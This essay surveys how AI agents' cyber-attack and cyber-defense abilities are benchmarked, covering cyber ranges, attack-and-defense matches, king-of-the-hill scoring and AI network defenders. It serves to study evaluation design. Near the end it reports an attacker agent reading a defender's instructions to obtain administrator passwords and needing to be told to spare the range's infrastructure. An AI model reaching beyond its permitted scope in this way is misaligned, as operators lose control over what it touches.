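A run that starts outside the network measures only the combined chance that an agent gets in and then reaches its target. If an agent succeeds in 5 of 20 such runs, a designer cannot tell whether it struggles to get in or to reach the target afterwards. Runs that start with a foothold inside the network measure the second stage on its own. If the agent succeeds in all 20 of those, the outer defenses are what stopped it in the earlier runs. If it succeeds in only 5, the difficulty lies inside. Defenders would spend their money differently in the two cases.

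The meaning of "hardened" may affect how AISI's results should be read. AISI believes its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, a level defined by attacks on hardened targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy, which follows many good security practices but has no active defenders, falls short of what Irregular means by "fully hardened".

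Irregular's figures also show that long ranges are worth building because they can separate models that score similarly on short challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's short network-attack challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, but on Zero Energy, Astra solved every completed run and Sol solved none. Zero Energy does not test evasion, a skill in which Astra had barely improved, scoring 52% to Sol's 51% on Irregular's evasion challenges.

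A series of ranges of graded difficulty can distinguish models that would all score zero on a single very hard range. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. According to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, Kimi completed the attack on a range called Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10. Kimi also solved a harder version of that range once. Neither model solved the Zero Energy range.

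### AgentCyberRange, an open set of ranges

AISI's ranges are not public, so other researchers cannot rerun its tests. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of ranges that anyone can download, along with the software that runs and scores them.

The benchmark covers two stages of an attack. In web exploitation, the agent looks for weaknesses in a public-facing website. This stage includes 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications. Eighteen were undisclosed when the team built the benchmark, 56 were already public, and the team added the other 36. In post-exploitation, which is everything an attacker does after gaining a first foothold, the agent tries to spread through one of eight simulated company networks. Together, the networks contain 156 hosts, of which 43 belong to an attack path and 113 are decoys.

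The attack route is planted, as in The Last Ones, and the agent can get different amounts of help finding it. At the lowest level, it gets only a starting address. At the next, it also learns which web pages are vulnerable or how the internal network is laid out. At the highest, it also gets details of the weaknesses. Comparing results across the levels shows where an agent fails, much as comparing two starting positions would in Zero Energy.

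Liu and colleagues limited agents to two hours per task, with at most 150 steps for web exploitation and 500 for post-exploitation. Each step is a single action by the agent, not a stage of the attack as in The Last Ones. They tested six models three times each without hints, and reported both the average success rate and the share of targets that a model reached in at least one of its three attempts.

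| Model | Web, average | Web, any of three | Post-exploitation, average | Post-exploitation, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

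The paper labels both measures "Pass@3", but only the second matches the usual meaning of pass@k. The gap between them reflects how much results varied between runs. GPT-5.5 found 31 web vulnerabilities over three attempts, but only 17 of those turned up in more than one attempt. The post-exploitation figures for Claude Opus 4.7 exclude 12 trials in which it refused to continue for safety reasons.

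With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's average rose to 33.0% on web exploitation and 46.3% on post-exploitation. Much of the difficulty on websites was finding the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Inside the networks, agents wasted effort on decoys and failed to search compromised machines for information that would have led them further.

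The website and network parts treat unexpected routes differently. For websites, the scoring software confirms that an attack had a real effect, then gives credit only if the page matches an entry on a list of known vulnerabilities. Agents found flaws not on the list, including a previously unknown one in a popular project, so the web scores understate what they achieved. For networks, the software looks for markers on each host, including some that only an administrator can reach. Checking for control of the machine suits open-ended attacks better because the designers don't have to foresee every route.

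These scores are not comparable with AISI's. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens, while AgentCyberRange stops every task after two hours. Its networks also include some defenses, such as antivirus software and, in selected ranges, a defending AI agent. Agents could often adapt when antivirus software removed their tools, but they were much worse at avoiding detection and repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services meant to reveal intruders.

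## Matches in which agents attack and defend at once

AISI's Zero Energy range had no live defenders. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at the research organisation RAND conclude in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that useful assessments now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

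In the attack-and-defense format, the entrants supply the defenders, so the defense gets stronger as the entrants do. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) urged the security community to switch to this format after CAI, an agent developed by their employer, Alias Robotics, won several jeopardy contests that year.

### How a match works

A match between two agents usually runs like this:

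1. The organisers give each side a copy of the same services, with the same weaknesses.
2. At the start of each round, the platform puts a new flag in each copy. Flags from earlier rounds stop earning points.
3. Each agent looks for weaknesses in its own copy, uses them to attack the other copy, and repairs its own.
4. An availability check tests each service by using it as a customer would.
5. The platform adds up the points and starts the next round. Repairs stay in place.

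Because the copies are identical, every weakness an agent finds exists in both its own service and its opponent's, so the agent has to decide whether to attack or repair first. Each new flag requires the attacker to break in again, past any repairs the defender has made.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was the first attack-and-defend contest played entirely by machines. In the final on August 4, 2016, seven automated systems played 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, scored highest, and DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to play in the human contest at DEF CON.

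The systems received compiled programs that they had never seen before. For each one, a system could submit a repaired replacement and an input that proved the original was vulnerable, either by crashing it in a controlled way or by making it leak secret data. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. In each round, each service earned

score = availability × security × evaluation

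Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two measures, one for how many automatic tests the program passed and one for how much extra memory and processing time it used. Security was 2 if no competitor broke into the service that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of competitors whose copies of the service the system broke into. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for the teams, also gives the score as the product of these three numbers.

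Price and colleagues multiplied the terms so that no team could win by excelling at only one. They illustrate this with two teams, one of which, team B, does nothing. The last row below applies the same formula to a team that switches its service off.

| Team A's strategy | Team A's score | Team B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Attack only | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
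| Defend only | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Do nothing | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Switch the service off | 0 × 2 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

Defending earned nothing extra against an opponent that never attacked. Patching a service also took it down for one round, in which it scored zero while competitors inspected the replacement. The organisers wanted this penalty to imitate the cost of downtime in real businesses.

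A short calculation shows how this affected strategy. Suppose a system breaks into no other services, so that each of its own services earns 2 points in a safe round and 1 point in a round when someone breaks in. Patching in advance costs 2 points, the value of the round spent offline. Waiting costs nothing if no attack succeeds. If one does, the system loses 1 point in that round and 2 more while it patches. If q is the chance of a successful attack, then

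expected loss from patching in advance = 2

expected loss from waiting = 3q

Waiting loses fewer points whenever q is below 2/3, assuming that the patch works and the system detects the attack immediately. Competitors broke into only 20 of the 82 services, so q averaged at most about 0.24, and waiting lost about 0.7 points per service. Price and colleagues likewise concluded that patching only after a successful attack would have raised scores, and that several teams lost points by repairing services nobody had broken into.

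The rules therefore gave teams a reason to delay defending, although the contest was meant to advance automated defense. In the qualifying round, the organisers had avoided this by testing every replacement against their own attacks and giving zero to any that blocked none. Price and colleagues suggest that using such attacks in the final might have encouraged more patching.

The availability score also had unplanned effects. Many of the programs were so small that a slight increase in memory use could reduce their score to zero, so the organisers had padded them with unnecessary data and calculations. Teams stripped out the padding and used the memory and processing time this saved for general protections that masked flaws without fixing them. One team's attacks left opponents' machines busy with useless work, which could slow their other services. Another team planted a decoy weakness in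 most of its replacements, and several opponents wasted attacks on it.

Price and colleagues advise designers to test a scoring rule on imaginary teams that only attack, only defend or do nothing. They also recommend telling competitors exactly what the organisers measure, which they had not done themselves. In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll complained that the event's video stream had shown two contradictory formulas. Fuzyll eventually found the overall formula at the bottom of a page in a brochure.

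### How the defenders' lead disappeared

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between teams of AI agents on a platform owned by the training company Hack The Box. Each team had one agent attacking and another defending, all running Claude Sonnet 4. Matches lasted 15 minutes. A team could earn 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user can read, 200 for one that requires administrator access, and up to 200 for keeping its services available.

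With two teams per match, there were 46 results to compare.

| Measure of success | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: patched and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: patched, kept full availability and had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded 54.3% of the time and attackers 28.3%. If both were equally likely to succeed, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. When a successful defense also had to keep the services up, the defenders' lead disappeared, and neither of the two remaining gaps was statistically significant. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login, and lost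 points when services failed.

The sample is too small to establish the near parity between attack and defense that Balassone and colleagues describe. In the comparison with defenders that kept full availability, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point advantage for defense to a 22-point advantage for attack. Defenders also started with administrator access to their own machines, while attackers started with only an address. People had to redirect agents that got stuck. The strictest measure gave defenders credit even if the opponent had never found a weakness.

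Flags rarely decided these matches. Twelve of the 23 were draws, mostly because neither team captured anything and both kept their services running. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but in two of those both teams captured a user flag and the team with better availability won, so only one match came down to flags. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) used the same agent software to set different models against each other in 20-minute matches on ten machines, and most of those also ended in ties. If the entrants can't break in, the format is a poor test of their ability to attack, and the defenders face little pressure.

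### CyberArena

CyberArena, published in October 2026 by researchers from 2077AI, the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions, had much stronger entrants. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, describes 466 valid matches among 12 entrants, each a model paired with a harness. A match has three rounds of 20 minutes, and both agents attack and defend throughout. Each side has a private copy for development and a live copy that its opponent can reach.

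Agents may rewrite source code and restart their services. A separate program checks that each service responds and still does its job, so an agent that blocks all traffic loses availability points. In each round, the platform plants new targets, which can require the attacker to read data, write data or run code.

The team took 14 of its 40 tasks from earlier attack-and-defense contests and based 26 on publicly known vulnerabilities in open-source software. AI agents helped to build and check the tasks:

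- The task builders deployed a vulnerable version and a repaired version of each service. A test attack had to succeed on the first and fail on the second, and both had to pass the availability check.
- Three AI reviewers looked for broken rules, ways to cheat and vulnerabilities that agents could not exploit. Another AI acted as judge.
- After up to four rounds of revision, the researchers reviewed the tasks themselves.

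These checks guard against penalizing a defender for a correct patch. If the test attack also worked on the repaired version, the defender could still lose its flag. If the repaired version failed the availability check, the defender would lose points.

| Entrant | Harness | Score | Win rate | Cost per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 78.6 | 0.83 | $17.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.8 | 0.86 | $30.60 |
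| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 68.5 | at most 0.59 | $4.70 |

The other nine entrants scored between 56.3 and 67.1. The top three used different harnesses, so their scores don't differ only because of the models. Comparisons within one harness isolate the effect of the model better. In Claude Code, Opus 5 scored 8.8 points more than Opus 4.8, and in Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 6.5 points more than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

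The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 the same 40 tasks without an opponent, with two attempts at each. All three solved 30 of them. When those 30 tasks came up in matches, the models' third-round capture rates were 52%, 37% and 35% respectively. A test without defenders would have hidden the gap between Sol and the other two, because all three would have scored 100% on these tasks.

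Patches probably caused much of the drop, since defenders had at least 40 minutes to make repairs before the third round. But the agents also had to divide their time between attack and defense, and they got only one try at each round. Choosing tasks that all three models had already solved also made some decline likely, because a model that solved a task once in two attempts may have been lucky. The drop therefore reflects the whole change from solo puzzles to matches, not just the effect of patching.

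Sol stood out for its speed in defense. In the first round, its median time to a first patch was 2.3 minutes, while the other entrants' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. But it often failed to shut out an opponent that had already got in. After losing a flag in one round, Sol lost another in the next 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the others.

One match between Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much timing matters. Sol captured a flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service at 1.2 minutes. It then tested the patch with its own attack and fixed a similar flaw. Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerability and two variants, so it understood the weakness at least as well as Sol did. But it held back its repairs until all three were ready, at 18.9 minutes, long after it had lost the flag. Sol captured a flag in every round, and Opus 4.8 captured none.

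Entrants that attacked well also tended to defend well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two abilities (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). With only 12 entrants, the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.96, so the link is real but its strength is uncertain. The link was weaker for particular skills. Except in cryptography, a model that was especially good at attacking one kind of vulnerability was not necessarily good at defending against it, so a security team choosing a model to repair web services would still need to test it on that job.

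### Why switching a service off does not pay

CyberArena gives equal weight to three things: the rounds in which an agent captures its opponent's flag, the rounds in which it keeps its own, and the availability of its services. If each part runs from 0 to 1, the score for a three-round match is

score = 100 × (captures/3 + flags held/3 + availability) / 3

Suppose an agent captures one flag in a match. The table shows how its score would depend on what it does with its own service.

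| What the agent does | Flags held | Availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches before any attack succeeds | 3 | 1 | 77.8 |
| Loses one flag, then patches | 2 | 1 | 66.7 |
| Never patches and loses every flag | 0 | 1 | 44.4 |
| Switches the service off | 3 | 0 | 44.4 |

The last row is based on the most generous assumption, that a flag counts as held when nobody can reach it. Even so, an agent that switches its service off scores no more than one that leaves it running and loses every flag. If it could have held even one flag with the service running, it would have scored 11.1 points more by leaving it on. Under a stricter rule that gave no credit for flags in a service that is down, the score for switching off would fall to 11.1.

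Under the generous assumption, adding the parts can still reward an agent for switching its service off. An agent that holds only one flag and whose faulty patch has already cut availability to 0.5 would score 38.9, which is less than it would get with the service off. DARPA's multiplication prevents this, because zero availability makes the whole product zero. But it also removes credit for a successful attack made through the same service in that round, so designers who want to measure attack and defense separately have a reason to prefer addition.

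### From match results to ratings

Win rates are easy to read but unfair if some entrants face harder opponents. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which models play a strategy game, entrants played between 3 and 15 matches each against different mixes of opponents. The benchmark therefore supplements points per match with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for uneven tournaments.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each entrant i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

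chance that i beats j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely, usually counting a draw as half a win. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the model predicts that A will beat B in 67% of matches and that B will beat C just as often. It also predicts that A will beat C in 80% of matches, even if the two have never met.

Many leaderboards convert these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that Elo gives more weight to recent results, while Bradley-Terry treats all results equally. Equal weighting makes sense for a model that doesn't change between matches.

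CyberArena's 12 entrants make 66 pairs, and playing every pair on each of the 40 tasks would have taken 2,640 matches. That was too many to run, so after 48 calibration matches the team scheduled batches of 24, choosing matches likely to reveal the most about the entrants. The team's own statistical model separately estimates how well each entrant attacks, defends and keeps services available. The model also accounts for the difficulty of the task, the type of vulnerability, the round, and what happened in the previous round.

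The team updated these estimates after every batch. By the 22nd batch the scores were changing little, even though Gemini 3.7 Flash had joined only in the 15th batch and Claude Opus 5 in the 18th.

The researchers then ranked the entrants with Bradley-Terry as a check. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.85. This statistic compares every pair of entrants:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

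With 66 pairs and no ties, 0.85 means that the two methods agreed on the order of 61 pairs and disagreed on five. One of the five was the top pair, where Bradley-Terry ranks Claude Opus 5 first and CyberArena's method ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first. Opus 5 won three of their direct matches, lost two and drew three, and the difference in ranking was not statistically significant.

The two methods can disagree because Bradley-Terry uses only wins, losses and draws, while CyberArena's score also reflects how well each side did within a match. An agent that wins often but narrowly can have a higher win rate and a lower average score than one that wins less often but by wide margins. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a paper on agents that play a card game, found a similar disagreement between a rating based on individual games and a ranking based on matches won.

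The late arrivals and the agreement with Bradley-Terry suggest that the overall ranking is fairly stable, but they are weak evidence that either of the top two models is better than the other.

### Whether such a contest can saturate

Evaluators would benefit from a test that stays hard. Kovacs (2026) reported how quickly models beat AISI's most difficult range in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. 机器之心 argues that CyberArena can't saturate in this way, because a stronger model will also face stronger opponents.

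The scoring supports this in a narrow sense. Every flag that one agent captures is a flag that the other fails to hold, so on the formula above the two sides' scores must add up to

score A + score B = 100 × (2 + availability A + availability B) / 3

If both entrants keep their services fully available, their scores total 133.3 and average 66.7. Better entrants cannot raise that average, so they can never all reach 100. The published scores fit this pattern, since their average must lie between about 61 and 68.

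For the same reason, the scores can't measure absolute progress. Doubling every strength in a Bradley-Terry model changes none of its predictions, because the model uses only ratios. If all 12 entrants became far better at both attack and defense, next year's table could look the same as this year's. Sol's 78.6 shows that it did well against these opponents, but a government can't use that score to determine whether Sol has crossed a fixed threshold of danger.

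The contest could also saturate, meaning it would no longer separate strong models. If both agents patched every vulnerability before either could use it, every match would end in a draw at 66.7 points each. The 40 tasks are fixed, and three models could already solve 30 of them when nobody was defending. Future models may also have seen the 26 public vulnerabilities in training. To stay informative, the contest would need new tasks as well as new opponents.

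Entrants could write tasks for one another. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), coding agents hide bugs in software for their opponents to find. A fresh copy of the model that hid the bug must first find and remove it, which keeps out unsolvable tasks. The tasks get harder as the models improve, but a model can't set a task that is too hard for it to solve itself.

Relative ratings also depend on who enters. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 matches, so A ranks first. A third agent, C, then plays 100 matches against each of them, losing 60 to A and 95 to B. A now has 120 wins and B has 135. Bradley-Terry ranks entrants by total wins when all pairs play equally often, so B moves into first place even though neither A nor B has changed. *Leaderboard Hacking* showed that in arenas where people vote between two models' answers, someone who can choose which models to enter can exploit Bradley-Terry to raise many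 models' ranks substantially.

A cyber defender's score can depend heavily on which attacker it faces. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) found that the same defender scored −136 against one simulated attacker and −843 against another.

Opponents that never change would provide a fixed point of comparison. *Alpha-Kitten*'s evaluation includes two, one that plays at random and one that follows set rules. A cyber contest could similarly keep an old agent in the pool, though that agent would stop being useful once every new entrant beat it easily.

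*CyberDual* (2026), a benchmark in which one agent hides an attack in a software change and another reviews it, proposes saving every valid attack, showing it to every reviewer, and scoring attackers and reviewers separately. Two reviewers tested months apart would then face identical attacks, as they would in a standalone defense task, but the saved attacks couldn't adapt to a patch as a live opponent could.

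## Tests of keeping control over time

In king of the hill, unlike in an attack-and-defense match, nobody controls the shared target at the start. A competitor has to break in and then keep the others out.

### How a player becomes king and earns points

The online training company TryHackMe runs a public version of the game in which up to ten players attack one machine for 60 minutes. A player who gains administrator access adds their username to a particular file and becomes king. BigFawn, in *King of the hill overview*, explains that the king earns 10 points for each full minute in that position. If the king changes partway through a minute, nobody gets the points for it. Players can also submit flags hidden on the machine, which are worth more if they are harder to reach. The total is

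score = 10 × (full minutes as king) + flag points

The player with the highest total wins, even if someone else is king at the end. Suppose player A becomes king after 5 minutes, B takes over at 17:20, and C takes over at 52:40 and stays king until the game ends.

| Player | Time as king | Full minutes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5:00 to 17:20 | 12 | 120 |
| B | 17:20 to 52:40 | 34 | 340 |
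| C | 52:40 to 60:00 | 7 | 70 |

A captured the machine first but loses to B, who held it longer. To win, A would need to earn over 220 more points from flags than B. Under one-time capture, all three players would get the same credit for breaking in, and a ranking by speed would put A first.

The full-minute rule can also hide skill. Two players who take the machine from each other every 50 seconds would earn nothing for control, even if both were better than B.

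A king could keep rivals out by making the machine useless, so the rules forbid shutting it down or blocking all communication. Players may stop a service only if they can't patch it any other way. Moderators enforce these rules with bans. iTnews' *Network King of the Hill* (2013) describes an older contest whose scoring included this requirement. Teams earned points for each minute in which they both controlled the target and kept its services running.

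TryHackMe's rules would need changes before they could be used for AI agents. They ban scripts that automatically attack or secure the machine, which would rule out most of what an agent does. The program that records which player is king also runs on the contested machine. A player with administrator access may be able to stop or alter it, although TryHackMe's *Guide to King of the Hill* tells players not to. An AI benchmark would need to check who is king in a way that competitors could not tamper with.

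According to TryHackMe's *King of the Hill is changing*, players can vote to reset the machine if it becomes unusable, but not if someone has only patched it. Without this limit, locked-out players could vote to restore the weaknesses the king had fixed.

### A different game with the same name

The DEF CON contest finals also include challenges called king of the hill, but no team takes control of a shared machine. Under the organizers' rules for the 2021 finals, each team connected to its own address and competed for the best solution (Order of the Overflow, 2021). At every scoring interval, the top five places earned 10, 6, 3, 2 and 1 points, and tied teams earned the same number.

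A late leader can win this game too. Suppose team A has the only solution for 20 intervals, and then team B submits a better one and leads for the next 60. A gets 20 × 10 + 60 × 6 = 560 points, and B gets 60 × 10 = 600. The result is much closer than it would be under TryHackMe's rules because second place still earns points. B also can't lock A out, so A can improve its solution and retake the lead.

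The organisers retired challenges instead of resetting them. A challenge moved through several stages as the teams' solutions approached the best possible, and it spent at least two hours in each of the last three stages before retirement. In the 2025 finals, the challenge changed after every round. In an example from SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), teams had to write the shortest program that reads a flag, with more characters banned each round. King of the hill remains in use, and CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) lists it among the challenges in the May 2026 qualifier.

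King-of-the-hill points made up 30% of a team's total in 2021, with 35% each for attack and defense. A team can therefore lead in king of the hill and still lose the event. In the organisers' results, *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018), PPP had the most king-of-the-hill points, 200 to DEFKOR00T's 164, but finished second overall with 914 points to DEFKOR00T's 940.

A good result in the DEF CON version shows that a team can keep improving a solution under competition, but not that it can hold a computer against intruders. Anyone comparing scores from two king-of-the-hill contests should first check which game each one used.

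### What the format adds and what it mixes together

A player who only has to capture a flag can leave the machine in any state afterwards, but the king in a king-of-the-hill game has to keep control of it. That means keeping their own access, removing rivals who are already inside, and fixing the weaknesses that let everyone in, without breaking the services. CyberArena tests part of this by recording how often an entrant that has lost a flag loses another in the next round.

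The number of minutes held depends on all these skills and on other things, such as the advantage of an early lead. If A gets in after 2 minutes and repairs every weakness a minute later, A can hold the machine for the remaining 58 minutes and score 580. A rival who would have got in after 3 minutes and 30 seconds, only 90 seconds later than A, scores zero.

As in attack-and-defense matches, the result also depends on the opponents. Holding the machine for 40 minutes against nine weak players may take less skill than holding it for 10 minutes against strong ones.

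The timing of resets can also decide the winner. Suppose A takes the machine after 5 minutes and holds it until a reset, and B then needs 3 minutes to get in and keeps control until the end. A later reset gives A more time in control and B less.

| Time of reset | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 250 | 270 |
| 40 minutes | 350 | 170 |

The players do equally well in both games, but the later reset changes the winner. Fixed reset times and many matches against different opponents would make such results fairer. Frequent resets would also give slow starters more chances, but if the machine resets every 15 minutes, no agent can show that it can keep control for an hour.

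### AI defenders on simulated networks

Cybench, ExploitGym, AgentCyberRange and CyberArena all use other formats. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier research and names no AI benchmark in which agents compete for a shared machine. The survey dates from April 2026 and may have missed a later or little-known benchmark that uses the pure format.

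*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tests something close to keeping control over time. The defender starts in control of a network and tries to keep an attacking agent out, which adds the live opposition that Zero Energy lacked. The researchers count how many flags or machines the attacker captures, with and without a defender, rather than awarding points for time in control.

The researchers began with two networks on MHBench, an open-source platform, and limited each session to 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker throughout. They tried three ways of placing the defenders: one agent on a single machine, a separate agent on every machine, and one agent with administrator access to the whole network. The table shows the attacker's results when Opus 4.6 was also the defender.

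| Placement of defenders | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with access to every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine made little difference in the larger network because the attacker could use other machines with the same weakness. The researchers tried the defender in three positions, and in one the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defense. The two broader placements were equally effective, but on the larger network 30 separate agents cost $63 to run, while one agent with access to everything cost $1.31.

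In summarizing their results, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. That range excludes the single-machine defenders, against which the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags.

On the larger network, the attacker captured nothing because the defenders' firewall settings made every server unreachable. Real customers couldn't have used the services either, so CyberArena would have deducted availability points.

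In one of the single-machine tests, the defender locked itself out by blocking all connections to the web server it was protecting. The attacker could no longer reach the server or a machine behind it, and captured 18 flags instead of 20. If defense is scored by the number of flags lost, this accident counts as a small success.

### Longer tests with very few runs

The researchers then used two larger exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government training. One simulates a company network and the other simulates two organisations, a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and received the network plans, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring system. The attacker had to discover the network for itself.

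Besides Opus 4.6, the researchers tested alias2-mini as a defender. This is a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

| Network | Defender | Machines captured | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | None | All 15, plus one outside the original plan | About 48 h over several sessions |
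| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

Only four of these runs had a defender, one for each combination of model and network. That is too few to estimate how often either model would succeed, especially since the researchers saw defenders behave differently from run to run.

On the company network, Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker down but did not stop it. The model changed the passwords but failed to secure the monitoring system, which had recorded them. The attacker found the new passwords there and took over the system that manages the company's user accounts.

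The 55% figure apparently comes from the drop from 11 captured machines to six, since 6/11 is about 55%. But an earlier session without a defender also ended with six machines captured, after some workstations crashed. The delay is better evidence that the defender helped, though it too comes from a single run.

The smaller model detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but made no lasting difference. Four hours in, it turned off password login on its own machine before setting up another way to log in, and could no longer defend the network. The attacker had already taken over the user accounts after 1 hour and 44 minutes, so the lockout was not the only cause of the defeat. The model had also left the original passwords in place.

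Both defenders kept all their machines in the two-organisation exercise, but for different reasons. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The smaller model put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed mainly because the organisations already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. A score of zero captured machines could therefore mean either that the defender was effective or that the network was already hard to enter.

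The runs also differed in length, which makes them harder to compare. Without a defender, the attacker needed several long sessions to capture everything, and in one session of 4 hours and 10 minutes it captured only three machines. The smaller model's run lasted about as long, so the fairest comparison is between those three machines and the none captured in that run. The researchers stopped both defended runs when the attacker was no longer making progress.

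The attacker was also easier to detect than a careful human might be. The researchers told it to be stealthy, but it still set off thousands of alerts, so they think their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect real attacks.

In an earlier run, the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, because both agents worked from the same computer. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. They also had to tell attackers explicitly to leave the range's own infrastructure alone.

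Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect these tests to resist saturation for the same reason that 机器之心 gave for CyberArena, but their own results show how the tests could still stop distinguishing stronger defenders from weaker ones. With the broader placements on MHBench, a frontier model and a much smaller one both allowed zero flags, although the smaller model did far worse on the company network.

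The researchers all work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, and Alias Robotics sells AI defense. In *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026), the company promotes its models for defending networks semi-autonomously. This commercial interest is another reason for independent teams to repeat the experiments.

### Claude in contests for human teams

Human attackers can provide stronger and more varied opposition. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect networks while the organisers' red team tries to break in. Anthropic (2025) entered Claude in two of the contest's western regional events in 2025.

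In February, Claude placed 10th out of 28 teams in the 8-hour qualifier. The red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the human teams, so this rank probably overstates Claude's ability. In March, Claude placed 6th out of nine in the regional event, with 16 hours of defense over two days. Its opponents had qualified and were stronger. However, Claude again had an advantage because it did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras, which were impractical to copy for an AI entrant in the organisers' set-up.

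Claude kept some services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams. Its failures came largely from working for so long. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so Claude regularly summarized its progress and continued from the summaries. During the qualifier, it eventually stopped working on the task and began writing philosophical reflections.

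One server in the regional event displayed an animated aquarium whenever anyone logged in, and the text characters that formed the fish filled Claude's memory. A new copy of Claude then took over from an automatic summary, which omitted that Claude had been trying to log in. Claude never gained access to the server. A short puzzle would be unlikely to reveal this kind of failure.

Anthropic also entered Claude in five contests without live attackers:

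| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| PicoCTF, aimed at high school students | 297th of 10,460 teams, 32 of 41 challenges solved |
| Hack The Box's AI vs Human CTF | 30th of 161 teams, 19 of 20 solved |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 39th of about 180 teams, 15 of 30 solved |
| PlaidCTF | None solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | None solved |

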